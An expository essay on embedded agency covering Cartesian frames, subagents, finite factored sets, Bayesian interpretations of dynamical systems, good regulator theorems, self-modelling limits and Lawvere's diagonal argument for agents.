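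This definition of observation has some odd consequences. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so that every row contains the world m. The agent now controls nothing, because no row lies inside a fact that excludes m and no row lies outside a fact that includes it. Yet by the definition, the agent observes whether the meteor strikes, although it never exists in the world where this happens. All its options have the same result there, so it can carry out any conditional policy without doing anything. An agent with just one option also observes every fact. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts these results because it treats whatever the agent can condition its choices on as the closest thing to an input. An agent can therefore observe a fact, in this sense, without holding any information about it.

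### Moving the boundary

The simplest way to move the boundary is to swap the two sides. The dual of a frame does this by exchanging A and E, so the table's rows become columns. In the dual of the four-row umbrella table, the weather is the agent. It controls whether it rains but observes nothing, because it has no option such as "rain if there's no umbrella". Both readings are equally valid mathematically, just as either the thermostat or the room can be the agent.

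We can also describe the worlds in less detail by using a function from W to a smaller set V to replace each world in the table. Suppose we only care whether the agent gets wet, which happens only in nr. The four rows become "dry, dry", "wet, dry", "dry, dry" and "wet, dry". Garrabrant and colleagues count two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. Removing the duplicates leaves the same two rows that we get by coarsening the original two-row table, so seeing the weather gives the agent no extra control over whether it gets wet.

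Under a finer description of the world, an agent can stop counting as observing something. Suppose each world also records which of the four policies the agent followed, which gives eight worlds, one for each cell. The policy "umbrella only if it rains" no longer gives the same world in the rain as "umbrella" does, so it no longer counts as copying that option, and by the definition the agent no longer observes the rain. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* concludes that what an agent observes depends on the level of description, because the description has to leave out differences inside the agent. A full physical description of the world includes the insides of an embedded agent, so frames recover the ordinary sense of observation only after someone has chosen what to leave out.

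#### Subagents

Frames can also describe agents that overlap, which ordinary game theory has trouble with. C is a subagent of D if C's agent is playing a game whose outcomes are the options of D's agent. Formally, there is a frame Z that has D's options as its worlds, and feeding Z's results into D's table gives C, up to duplicates. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* uses this definition to cover two relationships that look quite different:

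- An **additive subagent** faces the same environment with fewer options, like someone who has made a commitment. The agent of the two-row umbrella table is an additive subagent of the agent of the four-row table.
- A **multiplicative subagent** is a member of a team, and the rest of the team becomes part of its environment.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that restricting an agent's options and selecting a member of a team are together enough to produce every subagent. Whenever C is a subagent of D, one can restrict D's options so that C is a member of the resulting team.

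Shah's example of a team is Alice and Bob, either of whom can press a button. As a team, they fully control whether someone presses it. In Alice's frame, Bob is part of the environment, so she can ensure that someone presses the button but can't prevent it. The two individual frames don't determine the team's frame, because they leave open whether a third person might also press the button. Recording who pressed it would remove the ambiguity.

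Whether one agent is a subagent of another depends only on their options. Suppose that Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. She is a member of the Alice-and-Bob team, which can have either cake or pie, so she is a subagent of the team. But if Alice commits to not asking Bob, her remaining options are cake and pie, and her frame is then equivalent to the team's. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice. This would be impossible if subagents were physical parts, because a part cannot contain the whole it belongs to.

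#### Four operations

Garrabrant defines four operations that move options around. *Committing* and *externalising* produce subagents, while *assuming* and *internalising* do the same on the environment's side.

| Operation | What it does | Umbrella example |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | Deletes some of the agent's options | Giving up both conditional policies turns the four-row table into the two-row table |
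| Assuming | Deletes some of the environment's options | Assuming rain leaves a single column, with ur and nr as the only results |
| Externalising | Moves part of the agent's choice into the environment | Externalising the umbrella in the two-row table leaves one row and four columns |
| Internalising | Moves part of the environment's choice into the agent | Internalising the weather in the two-row table leaves four rows and one column |

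Externalising does not undo internalising. In the two-row table, the agent can't see the weather. If we internalise the weather, the agent chooses freely among ur, us, nr and ns, which leaves nothing for the environment to determine. If we then externalise the weather, the environment again determines whether there is rain or sun, and the agent must settle what it would do in each case. It picks ur or nr for rain and us or ns for sun, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 options, which are exactly the rows of the four-row table.

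The round trip therefore gives the agent the ability to respond to the weather. Applied to the four-row table, it returns the same table, because that agent could already respond to the weather. More generally, according to the Alignment Newsletter, an agent observes a fact if and only if internalising and then externalising that fact leaves the frame unchanged.

Externalising also provides a notion of time. Suppose Alice plays chess against Bob, and her options are complete strategies for the game. Bob's first reply isn't observable in this frame, because Alice's first move can't depend on it. If we externalise her first move, the remaining agent is Alice from her second move onwards, who does observe Bob's reply. Repeating this gives a sequence of frames in which Alice loses control over her earlier moves and gains observations. These time steps follow from the table, whereas a Moore machine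 includes them in its definition.

### A machine-checked version

Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist who works on computer-checked proofs, began formalising the theory in HOL, a theorem prover for higher-order logic. Kumar restricted the work to frames in which the agent and the environment each have finitely many options, because HOL makes it awkward to define a category whose objects don't form a set. For any two frames, the category must also contain a frame whose agent's options are the morphisms between them, so the collection becomes too large once infinite frames are allowed. Garrabrant thought the restriction would lose little, having mostly imagined finite cases, although extending the theory to randomised strategies would require infinite frames.

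Kumar also found a counterexample to a claim in the sequence of posts that introduced the theory. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) had stated that when two frames are summed, giving an agent that can choose from either original agent's options, the combined agent controls exactly the facts that at least one of the original agents controls. Suppose one agent can only bring about world x and another can only bring about world y. Neither controls which world occurs, but the combined agent does, because it can choose between their options.

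Errors like this are a good reason to have a computer check the proofs. But a checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from the definitions, not that "observes" is a good definition of observation. The meteor example would still be odd if every proof were checked.

### Chu spaces, Dialectica categories and lenses

Like a lens, a morphism of frames consists of one map forward and one map back. The two are connected through Dialectica categories, which Valeria de Paiva developed in the 1980s from a method Kurt Gödel had used to interpret arithmetic.

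In one version of these categories, the objects are tables with a 0 or a 1 in each cell, so they are the same as Chu spaces over {0, 1}. The morphisms are again pairs g: A → B and h: F → E, but an implication replaces the equation:

if a·h(f) = 1, then g(a)⋆f = 1.

If 1 means that the agent gets what it wants, a Dialectica morphism from C to D guarantees that D's agent, using the translated option, succeeds whenever C's agent does. A Chu morphism requires the two to succeed in exactly the same cases, so every Chu morphism is also a Dialectica morphism. The converse is false, because there is a Dialectica morphism but no Chu morphism from a table whose only cell contains 0 to one whose only cell contains 1. The Dialectica condition holds there because the first table's agent never succeeds.

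In de Paiva's original version, the backward map takes a second argument, h: A × F → E, so the pair of maps is exactly a lens from (A, E) to (B, F). A morphism of Cartesian frames is therefore a lens in which the backward map does not depend on the agent's option and applying either map results in the same world.

These restrictions arise because lenses and frames describe different things. A lens carries signals, so the response that comes back may depend on what went out. In a frame, each option of the environment is a column, a function from A to W, so it already specifies a world for every option of the agent. A column is the same kind of function as k in an open game, which assigns an outcome to every move the player could make. But a frame includes a table of worlds, which an interface (A, A′) lacks. Results about wiring systems together with lenses therefore apply to frames only if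 someone supplies a table and checks that the wiring respects it.

### Whether frames capture embeddedness

Garrabrant introduced frames to address embedded agency by adding a first-person perspective to a third-person set of worlds, so that many of the problems "either disappear or become easier to address". Frames help with some of the difficulties that Demski and Garrabrant describe, namely the unclear boundary between agent and world and the fact that agents are made of parts. They do not help with the difficulty that an agent needs a model of the world that fits inside the agent.

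Frames do better than anything with a declared interface on the first test, whether the boundary is fixed beforehand. One can put several frames on the same worlds, relate them precisely, and move a choice across the boundary. But frames don't provide a way to find the boundary. W is a bare set, and any function from A × E to W is a frame. With four worlds, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to fill in a table of two rows and two columns, and nothing in W favours the one in which the agent chooses the umbrella over one in which it chooses the weather. Shah treats the atmosphere as an agent that "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt, and the definitions still apply. The Alignment Newsletter warns against expecting them to reveal how to find the agents inside a neural network.

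Every frame also assumes that the agent can freely choose any row, whatever column the environment takes, and the table gives the outcome of each combination. In a deterministic world only one of these outcomes ever happens, and the laws of physics don't describe anyone as choosing between rows. Shah concludes that frames don't apply directly to deterministic physics and instead model what agency looks like from the inside. This matters for the fourth test, which requires the agent to evaluate actions it won't take. A frame contains the outcomes of those actions, but only because the modeller has filled in every cell. Connecting frames to logical uncertainty is also an open problem, because the theory starts from a set of possible worlds, and an agent that reasons imperfectly may not know which worlds are possible.

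The second test requires a model inside the agent. In a frame, the agent is the set A, and no element of A is a model of the frame. "Carry the umbrella" labels one row and contains no information about the others. One could choose richer worlds, including some in which the agent has a copy of the table in its memory, but the theory does not define a relation between that copy and the frame. Size also limits this approach, because each subset of W gives a different frame, in which the agent freely picks a world from that subset. A set always has more subsets than elements (16 subsets and 4 elements in the umbrella example), so no set of worlds can contain a separate world to record each frame over it.

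Garrabrant anticipated part of this criticism. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* concedes that frames, like AIXI and other dualistic models, assume a separation between the agent and its environment. But a frame is one way of dividing up an embedded world, not a part of that world. On this view, the separation is an approximation with known limits, and one can replace it with another when it stops being useful.

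This is a good answer to the objection that frames treat the boundary between agent and world as part of reality, but it leaves open who draws that boundary. To decide by consulting a frame, Emmy would need to represent it in her head and work out what goes in its cells, and the theory doesn't explain how she could do either. The same problem arises with the fifth test. Committing and externalising describe well how an agent's options would change if it bound itself or split into parts, but the modeller applies these operations, not the agent.

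### Finite factored sets

By the 2021 summit, Garrabrant had moved on to finite factored sets, which drop the agent. A finite factored set is a finite set S with a collection of factors. Each factor sorts the elements of S into groups, and choosing one group from each factor always picks out exactly one element. For example, the four umbrella worlds have one factor for the umbrella and another for the weather, and the groups "umbrella" and "rain" together pick out ur.

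Other facts depend on these factors. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The history of "does it rain?" contains only the weather factor, while the history of "does the umbrella match the weather?" contains both. Two variables are independent, in a sense Garrabrant calls orthogonal, if their histories share no factors. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, so whether it rains comes before whether the umbrella matches the weather.

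The same four worlds also factor into "umbrella" and "matches the weather". In this factorisation, the weather depends on both factors and comes after them. Unlike with frames, evidence can help to decide between the two factorisations. Suppose the agent carries an umbrella on a third of days and, independently, it rains on a quarter of days. The agent's choice then matches the weather on a quarter of the days when it carries the umbrella and three quarters of the days when it doesn't, so "umbrella" and "matches" are not independent. The second factorisation requires them to be independent, so it is ruled out. Garrabrant's method uses such patterns to infer that carrying the umbrella comes before matching the weather.

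Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes from data start with a list of variables. If the list contained only "umbrella" and "matches", these methods could show that the two are related but not which comes first. Garrabrant's method can show the order because it also includes variables that nobody listed, in this case the weather. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* had already set the aim of deriving variables from a space of possible worlds, and factored sets came closer to doing so.

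The change also removed some of what made frames useful for describing agents. A frame allows several pairs of options to lead to the same world, as in the four-row table, where eight cells contain four worlds. In a factored set, each combination of groups gives a different element. A frame also has two sides, one of which represents the agent, whereas a factored set can have any number of factors, with none of them marked as the agent's. To get an agent back, the modeller has to draw the boundary by treating some factors as the agent's choices and the rest as the environment, which produces a Cartesian frame again.

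## Deciding when part of a world counts as a model of that world

Once a modeller has drawn a boundary, the agent is a set of states that change as inputs arrive. A puddle in the rain also fits this description. To claim that a part of the world has beliefs about the rest, and doesn't merely interact with it, the modeller needs a way to interpret the part's states as beliefs and a condition that some interpretations fail to meet.

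### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) propose such a condition in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They start with a machine that has states, inputs and an update rule. An observer then adds a set of hypotheses about the outside world and a model φ, where φ(s | h) is the probability of input s if hypothesis h is true. The observer also adds an interpretation map ψ, which gives each physical state y a probability distribution over the hypotheses. According to the observer, the machine in state y assigns probability ψ(h | y) to h.

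The reading is consistent if the machine's physical changes match Bayes' rule. Suppose a deterministic machine in state y receives s and moves to y′. Then every hypothesis h must satisfy

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / Σ ψ(k | y) φ(s | k), summed over all hypotheses k.

The left side is the belief assigned to the new state. The right side is the belief assigned to the old state, updated on the input. The machine doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as it moves to a state that is assigned the updated belief.

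The full definition also covers hidden worlds that change from step to step, and machines that update randomly. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor write the definition as an equation between two composite arrows in a category whose arrows are random processes, so it fits naturally into a compositional framework.

The condition doesn't depend on the machine's actual surroundings, so a machine can have beliefs that are consistent but wrong, for instance because someone has moved it to a place where its inferences no longer hold. The condition also imposes nothing when the denominator is zero, which happens when the machine receives an input that it supposedly considers impossible. The machine may then move to any state.

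### A coin counter

One of the paper's examples is a counter that records only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input. Suppose the inputs are flips of a coin that lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, with both hypotheses equally likely at first. If n is the number of heads minus the number of tails, state n can be read as giving the first hypothesis odds of 2^n to 1, or probability 2^n/(1 + 2^n).

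Heads is twice as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so Bayes' rule doubles the odds to 2^(n+1) to 1. The counter moves to n + 1, which represents those odds. Tails halves the odds and moves the counter to n − 1, which also matches. State 0 gives 1/2, the correct starting probability, so the reading passes.

Another reading might treat the counter as certain of whichever hypothesis is ahead:

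| State n | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1 |

The second reading fails on the first flip, because after one head Bayes' rule gives 2/3 and the reading gives 1. It fails again if the next flip is tails, because Bayes' rule never moves a reasoner from certainty back to 1/2.

But the second reading passes if the observer changes the model to one in which the coin has either two heads or two tails. Seeing one head then justifies certainty that the coin has two heads. Tails after heads is impossible under this model, so the condition allows the counter to return to 0. Whether a reading passes therefore depends on the model as well as the map.

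The condition is hard for physical devices to meet. Suppose the counter stops at 3. When another head arrives, Bayes' rule requires the probability to rise from 8/9 to 16/17, but the state stays the same, so the first reading fails. Noise causes a worse problem. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor prove that if a discrete machine has some chance of moving from any state to any other under every input, the only consistent readings assign the same belief to every state. Real agents are finite and noisy, so they would usually need a version that allows approximate updating. Biehl and Virgo (2022) acknowledge in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* that their extension of the theory doesn't allow it either.

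### Good regulators

In a 1970 paper, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that controls a system well and is not unnecessarily complex is a model of that system. They counted a regulator as a model if the system's state determines the regulator's state. The paper's title makes the broader claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, describes a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. The simplest regulator is a putter fixed at one angle, which counts as a model of the hole's location because a constant is a function of anything.

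Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem, with a different notion of model, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They assume the agent and the environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps. In each step, the agent acts, the environment responds and sends back a reading, and the agent updates its state. An observer chooses a "good set" G of joint states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R of joint states that the system never leaves once inside.

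The beliefs here are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in R. After each step, the new set must include every environment state compatible with the old set, the action and the reading. It may also include others, which amounts to forgetting.

By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, with sets G and R, exactly when, under this reading, the beliefs update consistently, at least one agent state has a non-empty belief, and the goal holds in every possibility that the agent considers.

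For example, suppose the earlier thermostat responds to the room's temperature after the room has changed, and the goal is that the heater is never on in a hot room or off in a cold one. The system now cycles through "on, cold", "on, mild", "off, hot" and "off, mild", and these four states form R. The state "on" means "the room is cold or mild", and "off" means "the room is mild or hot". If the thermostat is on and receives "mild", that input rules out "cold", but the thermostat stays on, so its state doesn't record this. The original thermostat, which responds one step late, visits all six joint states, so R must contain all of them, and each thermostat state means "the room could be at any temperature".

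The proof is short because the belief map is R in another notation. The theorem therefore shows that regulating and having beliefs of this kind are two descriptions of the same fact, and it doesn't reveal any further mechanism in the agent. It applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so a belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose states change with each clue to track the case. They don't have a measure of how far a given system is from the trivial case, and without one we can't use the theorem to identify which regulators have models in a more substantial sense.

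### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a related result, the internal model principle. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate it with four assumptions:

1. The world consists of an environment that nothing else affects, a "plant" that needs controlling, and a controller whose only input is the plant's state.
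2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
3. From then on, the controller's next state depends only on its own present state.
4. From then on, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

In this sense, one system models another if the states of the modelled system can be mapped onto the states of the model so that running the modelled system for a step and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then running the model for a step. Several states of the modelled system may map to the same state of the model.

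A street lamp could have a two-state timer and a sensor that corrects the timer if the lamp is on by day or off at night. Once the timer is correct, it alternates by itself, and its two states track day and night.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that the first three assumptions make the controller a model of the whole system, including the controller itself, and they explicitly connect this result with embedded agency. Adding the fourth assumption gives the traditional result, in which the controller models only the environment. They also prove that every model of this kind can be consistently interpreted in terms of beliefs. Each controller state represents the belief that the world is in one of the states that map to it. These beliefs are very limited because they take no account of observations and never overlap, whereas the thermostat's beliefs overlap at "mild".

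The theorem's result depends heavily on its assumptions. The third fails for a controller that has to keep reacting to noise, and Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth hard to motivate. When a reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, the explainer's author largely agreed, but added that the theorem's originators also claimed that working controllers in real life naturally satisfy the assumptions. That claim is empirical, and the proof does not support it.

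### One system, many interpretations

The coin counter can be read in many other ways. If the two possible coins land heads with probability 3/4 and 1/4, each head triples the odds, and the reading 3^n/(1 + 3^n) passes. A machine that counts heads and tails separately can be read in all the same ways, because subtracting one count from the other gives n. It can also be read as estimating the coin's bias, which could be any value between 0 and 1. Nothing inside either machine singles out one of these readings.

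Thobani argues that such a mapping isn't enough to make something a model, because even a rock on a beach can have one. In the example, a high first wave throws the rock up the beach and a low one drags it to the seabed. After that, the waves alternate between high and low. The rock also emits radiation at regular intervals, which serves as a clock. From the rock's location and clock together, we can work out the height of the current wave. If we group the rock's states by the wave height they accompany, the groups alternate as the waves do, so the rock meets the control theorists' criteria for a model. But someone would need an infinite list of clock states to tell which group the rock's state belongs to, and the rock doesn't use the groups for anything. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

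Virgo and colleagues accept that an observer has to choose where the agent's boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do and how it is doing it. They argue that this choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. An observer can measure how the counter updates and find that the second reading in the table fails for the 2/3 and 1/3 coins. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor add that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history, might favour one interpretation. Another option is to avoid relying on an observer, either by studying every possible boundary and goal or by treating the system's survival as its goal.

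This reply shows that not every reading is allowed, but it doesn't meet Thobani's demand. If Emmy has beliefs, they should help her act whether or not anyone is interpreting her.

Biehl and Virgo partly do this by including actions. In their definition, a system counts as an agent only relative to an interpretation in which its beliefs update correctly and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs and a reward. Suppose the counter can pay 0.58 for a bet that returns 1 if the next flip is heads, and it starts betting at n = 1. With the 3/4 and 1/4 coins, the probability of heads in that state is 0.625, so it should bet. With the 2/3 and 1/3 coins, the probability is only about 0.56, so it should wait until n = 2. At that price, its behaviour rules out the second pair of coins. But the reward is also part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes it, so an observer can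 make the second pair fit again by setting the price at 0.55. Actions constrain beliefs and goals jointly, so changing the assumed reward can make different beliefs fit the same behaviour.

Other work infers more from behaviour by looking at many tasks. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that does well on a rich enough family of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of how its environment changes. One can recover the model from the policies the agent adopts for different goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a similar result about memory: an agent with low average regret on certain prediction tasks must have different memory states for situations that the tasks distinguish. A doorstop has only one task, so it would not meet these conditions. These results answer the triviality objection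 better than interpretation maps alone, but they concern models of an environment and don't establish that the agent models itself.

### Models that include the agent

A complete model would need a different agent state for each state of the world, but the thermostat has only two states, while its world has six. Demski and Garrabrant describe this limit by saying that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." More generally, if an agent has a states and the rest of the world has b, the whole world has a × b, which is more than a whenever b is at least 2. Giving the agent more states doesn't help, because the number of world states grows by the same factor.

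This argument has two limits. First, it assumes a finite agent. The coin counter has infinitely many states, enough to give each combination of its own state and the coin's type a separate number. Second, it counts every state the world could be in. Once the street lamp has settled down, only two states of the whole system ever occur, so the two-state timer can track them completely, even though it is part of that system.

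Compressed models avoid the limit by letting one agent state stand for many world states. For example, the odd–even component of the earlier six-state ring has two states, each standing for three states of the ring. Its own dynamics correctly predict whether the ring's next state is odd or even, so it is a model of a world that includes it. But Baltieri and colleagues would class it as trivial, because its state gives no information about the rest of the ring.

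The corrected thermostat does better, since "on" excludes a hot room. We can extend its belief to include itself, so that "on" means "the heater is on and the room is cold or mild". The part about the heater is always true, because the thermostat has this belief only when the heater is on, but that part doesn't describe how the thermostat works. The controller's model of itself in the internal model principle is automatic in the same way.

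A quoted model is a description that the agent stores, such as a list of rules or a copy of its own source code. For example, a row of a million cells, each full or empty, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but if every cell copies its left neighbour at each step, the rule fits in a sentence. An agent made of some of those cells could store the rule, which would apply to the agent's own cells too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than the world could in principle know the true physics and the starting conditions exactly, but still work out their consequences only very roughly.

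A counting argument rules out storing every consequence at once, but it doesn't rule out storing a description that implies them all. An agent that stores only the description has to reason under logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what its own beliefs imply. Interpretation maps don't capture this, because they require each belief to update exactly by Bayes' rule, as if the agent already knew what each hypothesis predicts.

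They also only partly pass the second test, which requires the model to be inside the agent. The counter contains n, while the two coins, the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the map from n to beliefs are all part of the observer's interpretation. Biehl and Virgo state that the hidden states and rewards need to exist only mathematically, as part of that interpretation. This is a good way to define what a state means, but it leaves the agent without a representation of the world that it could inspect or revise.

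### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Many guarantees for Bayesian reasoners assume realizability, meaning that the reasoner gives the true world some probability from the start. This assumption fails for the coin counter if the coin is fair, because both of its hypotheses are then false. After 100 flips, n is typically about 8 away from zero, and at n = 8 the counter gives the first hypothesis a probability above 0.99. But n will almost surely change sign infinitely often, so the counter will keep swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, even though every update is consistent.

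Demski and Garrabrant list this endless oscillation among the possible effects of losing realizability. The agent's probabilities may also be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be far off, and it may fail to identify what causes what. Even without realizability, if a hypothesis starts with probability w, the agent's total prediction loss, measured in bits, exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log₂(1/w). For the counter, this bound is one bit, but it doesn't ensure good predictions of a fair coin, because both hypotheses predict the coin badly.

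The good regulator theorem avoids the problem because the observer can use the true environment as the model. An embedded agent has to supply its own hypotheses, and it doesn't have room to store a complete description of even one world. It could use quoted hypotheses, or a class of hypotheses built to contain agents like itself, but it would still have to work out what they predict.

More memory would not solve everything. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route, so the map will be wrong however much paper the mapmaker has.

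## The diagonal argument: when agents cannot represent every agent

The road builders defeat the mapmaker by reading the map and then doing something else. Similarly, an agent that can respond to other agents can differ from every agent on a list by responding to each one with a different action. This is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006; first published in 1969) derives Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox and results by Gödel and Tarski from a single theorem about fixed points. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function sends to itself.

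### The theorem as a table

Let A be a set of agents and B a set of actions, and let E(a, x) be the action that agent a takes when it faces agent x. E is a table with one row and one column for each agent. Row a is agent a's policy, a function from A to B.

The theorem is that if every function from A to B is a row of the table, then every map from B to B has a fixed point. The proof takes five steps:

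1. Take any map g from B to B.
2. Read down the diagonal of the table. The entry E(x, x) is what agent x does when it faces a copy of itself.
3. Apply g to each of these entries. This gives a function h from A to B, with h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
4. Every function from A to B is a row, so some agent a has h as its policy. That is, E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x.
5. Let x be a itself. Then E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

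With two actions, 0 and 1, the map "do the opposite" has no fixed point. It follows that no table with these actions can contain every policy. Here is a table for three agents, K, L and M, where 1 means "cooperate" and 0 means "defect":

| | Facing K | Facing L | Facing M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **L** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 1, and flipping each entry gives the policy 1, 0, 0. This policy differs from K's in the first column, L's in the second, and M's in the third, so none of them has this policy. It cooperates with agents that defect against themselves and defects against agents that cooperate with themselves.

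We could add a fourth agent, N, that treats K, L and M in this way. But N also needs a column, and the policy requires N to do the opposite of what it does when it faces itself. Whichever action we enter for N facing itself, N departs from the policy in that cell only. If we enter 0, for example, the larger table has no row 1, 0, 0, 1.

For a finite table, counting is enough to show that policies are missing, since three agents can't cover 2³ = 8 policies. The diagonal argument also works for infinite collections and gives a specific missing policy. Adding actions doesn't help, because any set with at least two elements has a map that moves every element. Higuchi shows that for ordinary sets and functions, the table can contain every policy only if there is at least one agent and exactly one action.

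Stopping agents from facing themselves doesn't help either. Yanofsky points out in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that the changed entries needn't lie on the diagonal, as long as every row has one. In the table above, we could flip K's action towards L, L's towards M and M's towards K. This gives the policy 1, 0, 1, which is also missing from the table. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in these arguments, but doesn't answer. For agents, the difficulty seems to come from being able to react to every member of a collection they are supposed to belong to.

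### The proof in a category with products

In a category, the theorem concerns only the category's arrows, which may be far fewer than all functions. Let 1 be an object with exactly one arrow from every object, such as a one-element set. An arrow a: 1 → A then acts as an element of A, and two such arrows, a and x, give an arrow ⟨a, x⟩: 1 → A × A. The product A × A also has a copying map Δ: A → A × A, which sends x to ⟨x, x⟩.

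Suppose that for every permitted map h: A → B there is an a: 1 → A such that

E∘⟨a, x⟩ = h∘x for every x: 1 → A.

Given a permitted map g: B → B, let h = g∘E∘Δ. This is a composite of permitted maps, so it is permitted too, and some a represents it. Taking x = a gives

E∘⟨a, a⟩ = h∘a = g∘E∘Δ∘a = g∘E∘⟨a, a⟩.

The arrow E∘⟨a, a⟩ is therefore a fixed point of g.

If the category has function spaces, currying turns E into a map from A to B^A. Lawvere first states the theorem for such maps, and calls a map point-surjective if it reaches every element of B^A. The proof needs only the slightly weaker condition above and, as Lawvere also notes, doesn't need function spaces.

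The condition requires an exact match, not just a close approximation. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, a page on a category theory wiki, gives an example in which the actions are points on a circle. A countable collection of policies can approximate every policy arbitrarily closely, yet rotating the circle has no fixed point.

The same thing can happen with two actions. Suppose the agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and their policies are all those that cooperate with only finitely many agents. There are countably many such policies, so each can have its own agent. For any policy and any million opponents, some agent in the collection treats those opponents exactly as the policy requires. This holds even for the policy that does to each agent the opposite of what that agent does to itself, although an agent that matches this policy on a million opponents can't be one of them.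 Such a collection might be good enough for many practical purposes.

### Four assumptions to give up

The diagonal argument assumes that all functions are permitted. If "do the opposite" isn't a permitted map, its lack of a fixed point causes no contradiction. Yanofsky notes that when sets carry extra structure that functions must preserve, there are fewer functions to represent. Requiring policies to be continuous is one example. These restrictions exclude some agents that one can describe.

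The diagonal argument assumes that **every agent always answers**. Programs can run forever, which makes a universal table possible. Higuchi notes that no program that always halts can evaluate every always-halting program with answers 0 and 1, but a program that sometimes runs forever can evaluate every program. For example, a program might run its opponent against itself and then do the opposite. When this program faces itself, it starts a simulation of itself facing itself, which starts another, and it never answers. "No answer" is the fixed point, because a program that waits for an answer before reversing it won't answer either.

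This works only if agents can't react to the absence of an answer. Yanofsky illustrates this with the strong liar paradox, in which a sentence says it is false or meaningless, so calling it meaningless makes it true. Similarly, an agent could cooperate if its opponent defects or gives no answer, and defect if its opponent cooperates. This reaction again has no fixed point, even with "no answer" as a third possible result. Programs can't react this way in general, because no program can always tell whether another will halt.

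A deadline makes a missing answer visible, so real software can't rely on this protection. But a deadline also limits which policies agents can carry out. A machine with a time limit can't simulate itself within that limit, which *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) treats as an instance of Lawvere's theorem. The same holds for other bounded devices, such as circuits of fixed depth, as long as simulation takes extra resources.

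The diagonal argument assumes that answers are deterministic. If an agent instead cooperates with probability p, doing the opposite means cooperating with probability 1 − p, and p = 1/2 is a fixed point. But randomising isn't enough if agents can react abruptly to probabilities. Suppose an agent always cooperates when its opponent's p is at most 1/2 and always defects otherwise. This reaction has no fixed point, so randomised policies also need a restriction such as continuity.

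**Agents can copy their input.** The function h uses x twice, once as the agent and once as its opponent. Linear logic, a system that tracks the use of resources, doesn't generally let a function duplicate its input, so it rules out this definition of h. This restriction would matter for an agent that could examine its opponent only by using it up. It doesn't help much with ordinary software, which anyone with access to the code can copy.

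### What the proof needs

*Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) removes every part of the categorical setting that the proof doesn't use. The proof needs a way to combine two objects, written A # A in place of A × A, and compatible copying maps. It doesn't need maps that recover one member of a pair, or a rule that the grouping makes no difference when three objects are combined. Any fixed object t can replace the object 1, and the arrows from t to A then serve as the elements of A.

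In the notation of the table, Roberts's fixed-point theorem requires a single agent a₀ such that

E(a₀, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x.

Then E(a₀, a₀) is a fixed point of g. A contradiction therefore requires only that the collection contain one policy, "do the opposite of what each agent does to itself", and that "the opposite" have no fixed point among the chosen actions. Partial or random answers help avoid the contradiction by supplying a fixed point, and restrictions on the permitted maps help by removing the policy. Copying is the only assumption on the list that the construction itself uses, and Roberts shows that only A and t need to be copied, in a compatible way.

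Roberts gives an example in which the objects are countably infinite sets and a map may send only finitely many elements to any one value, so an agent can't treat infinitely many opponents alike. The map that takes a pair and returns its first member isn't permitted, because infinitely many pairs share that member, so A × A isn't a product in the usual categorical sense. But the map that copies x to (x, x) is permitted. If the actions are the natural numbers, E(x, x) + 1 is a permitted policy that differs from every row of E. Requiring agents to distinguish between opponents in this way therefore doesn't avoid the diagonal argument.

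This proof doesn't work without copying, but removing copying doesn't make the table complete. With three agents and two actions, there are eight possible policies, so at least five have no agent.

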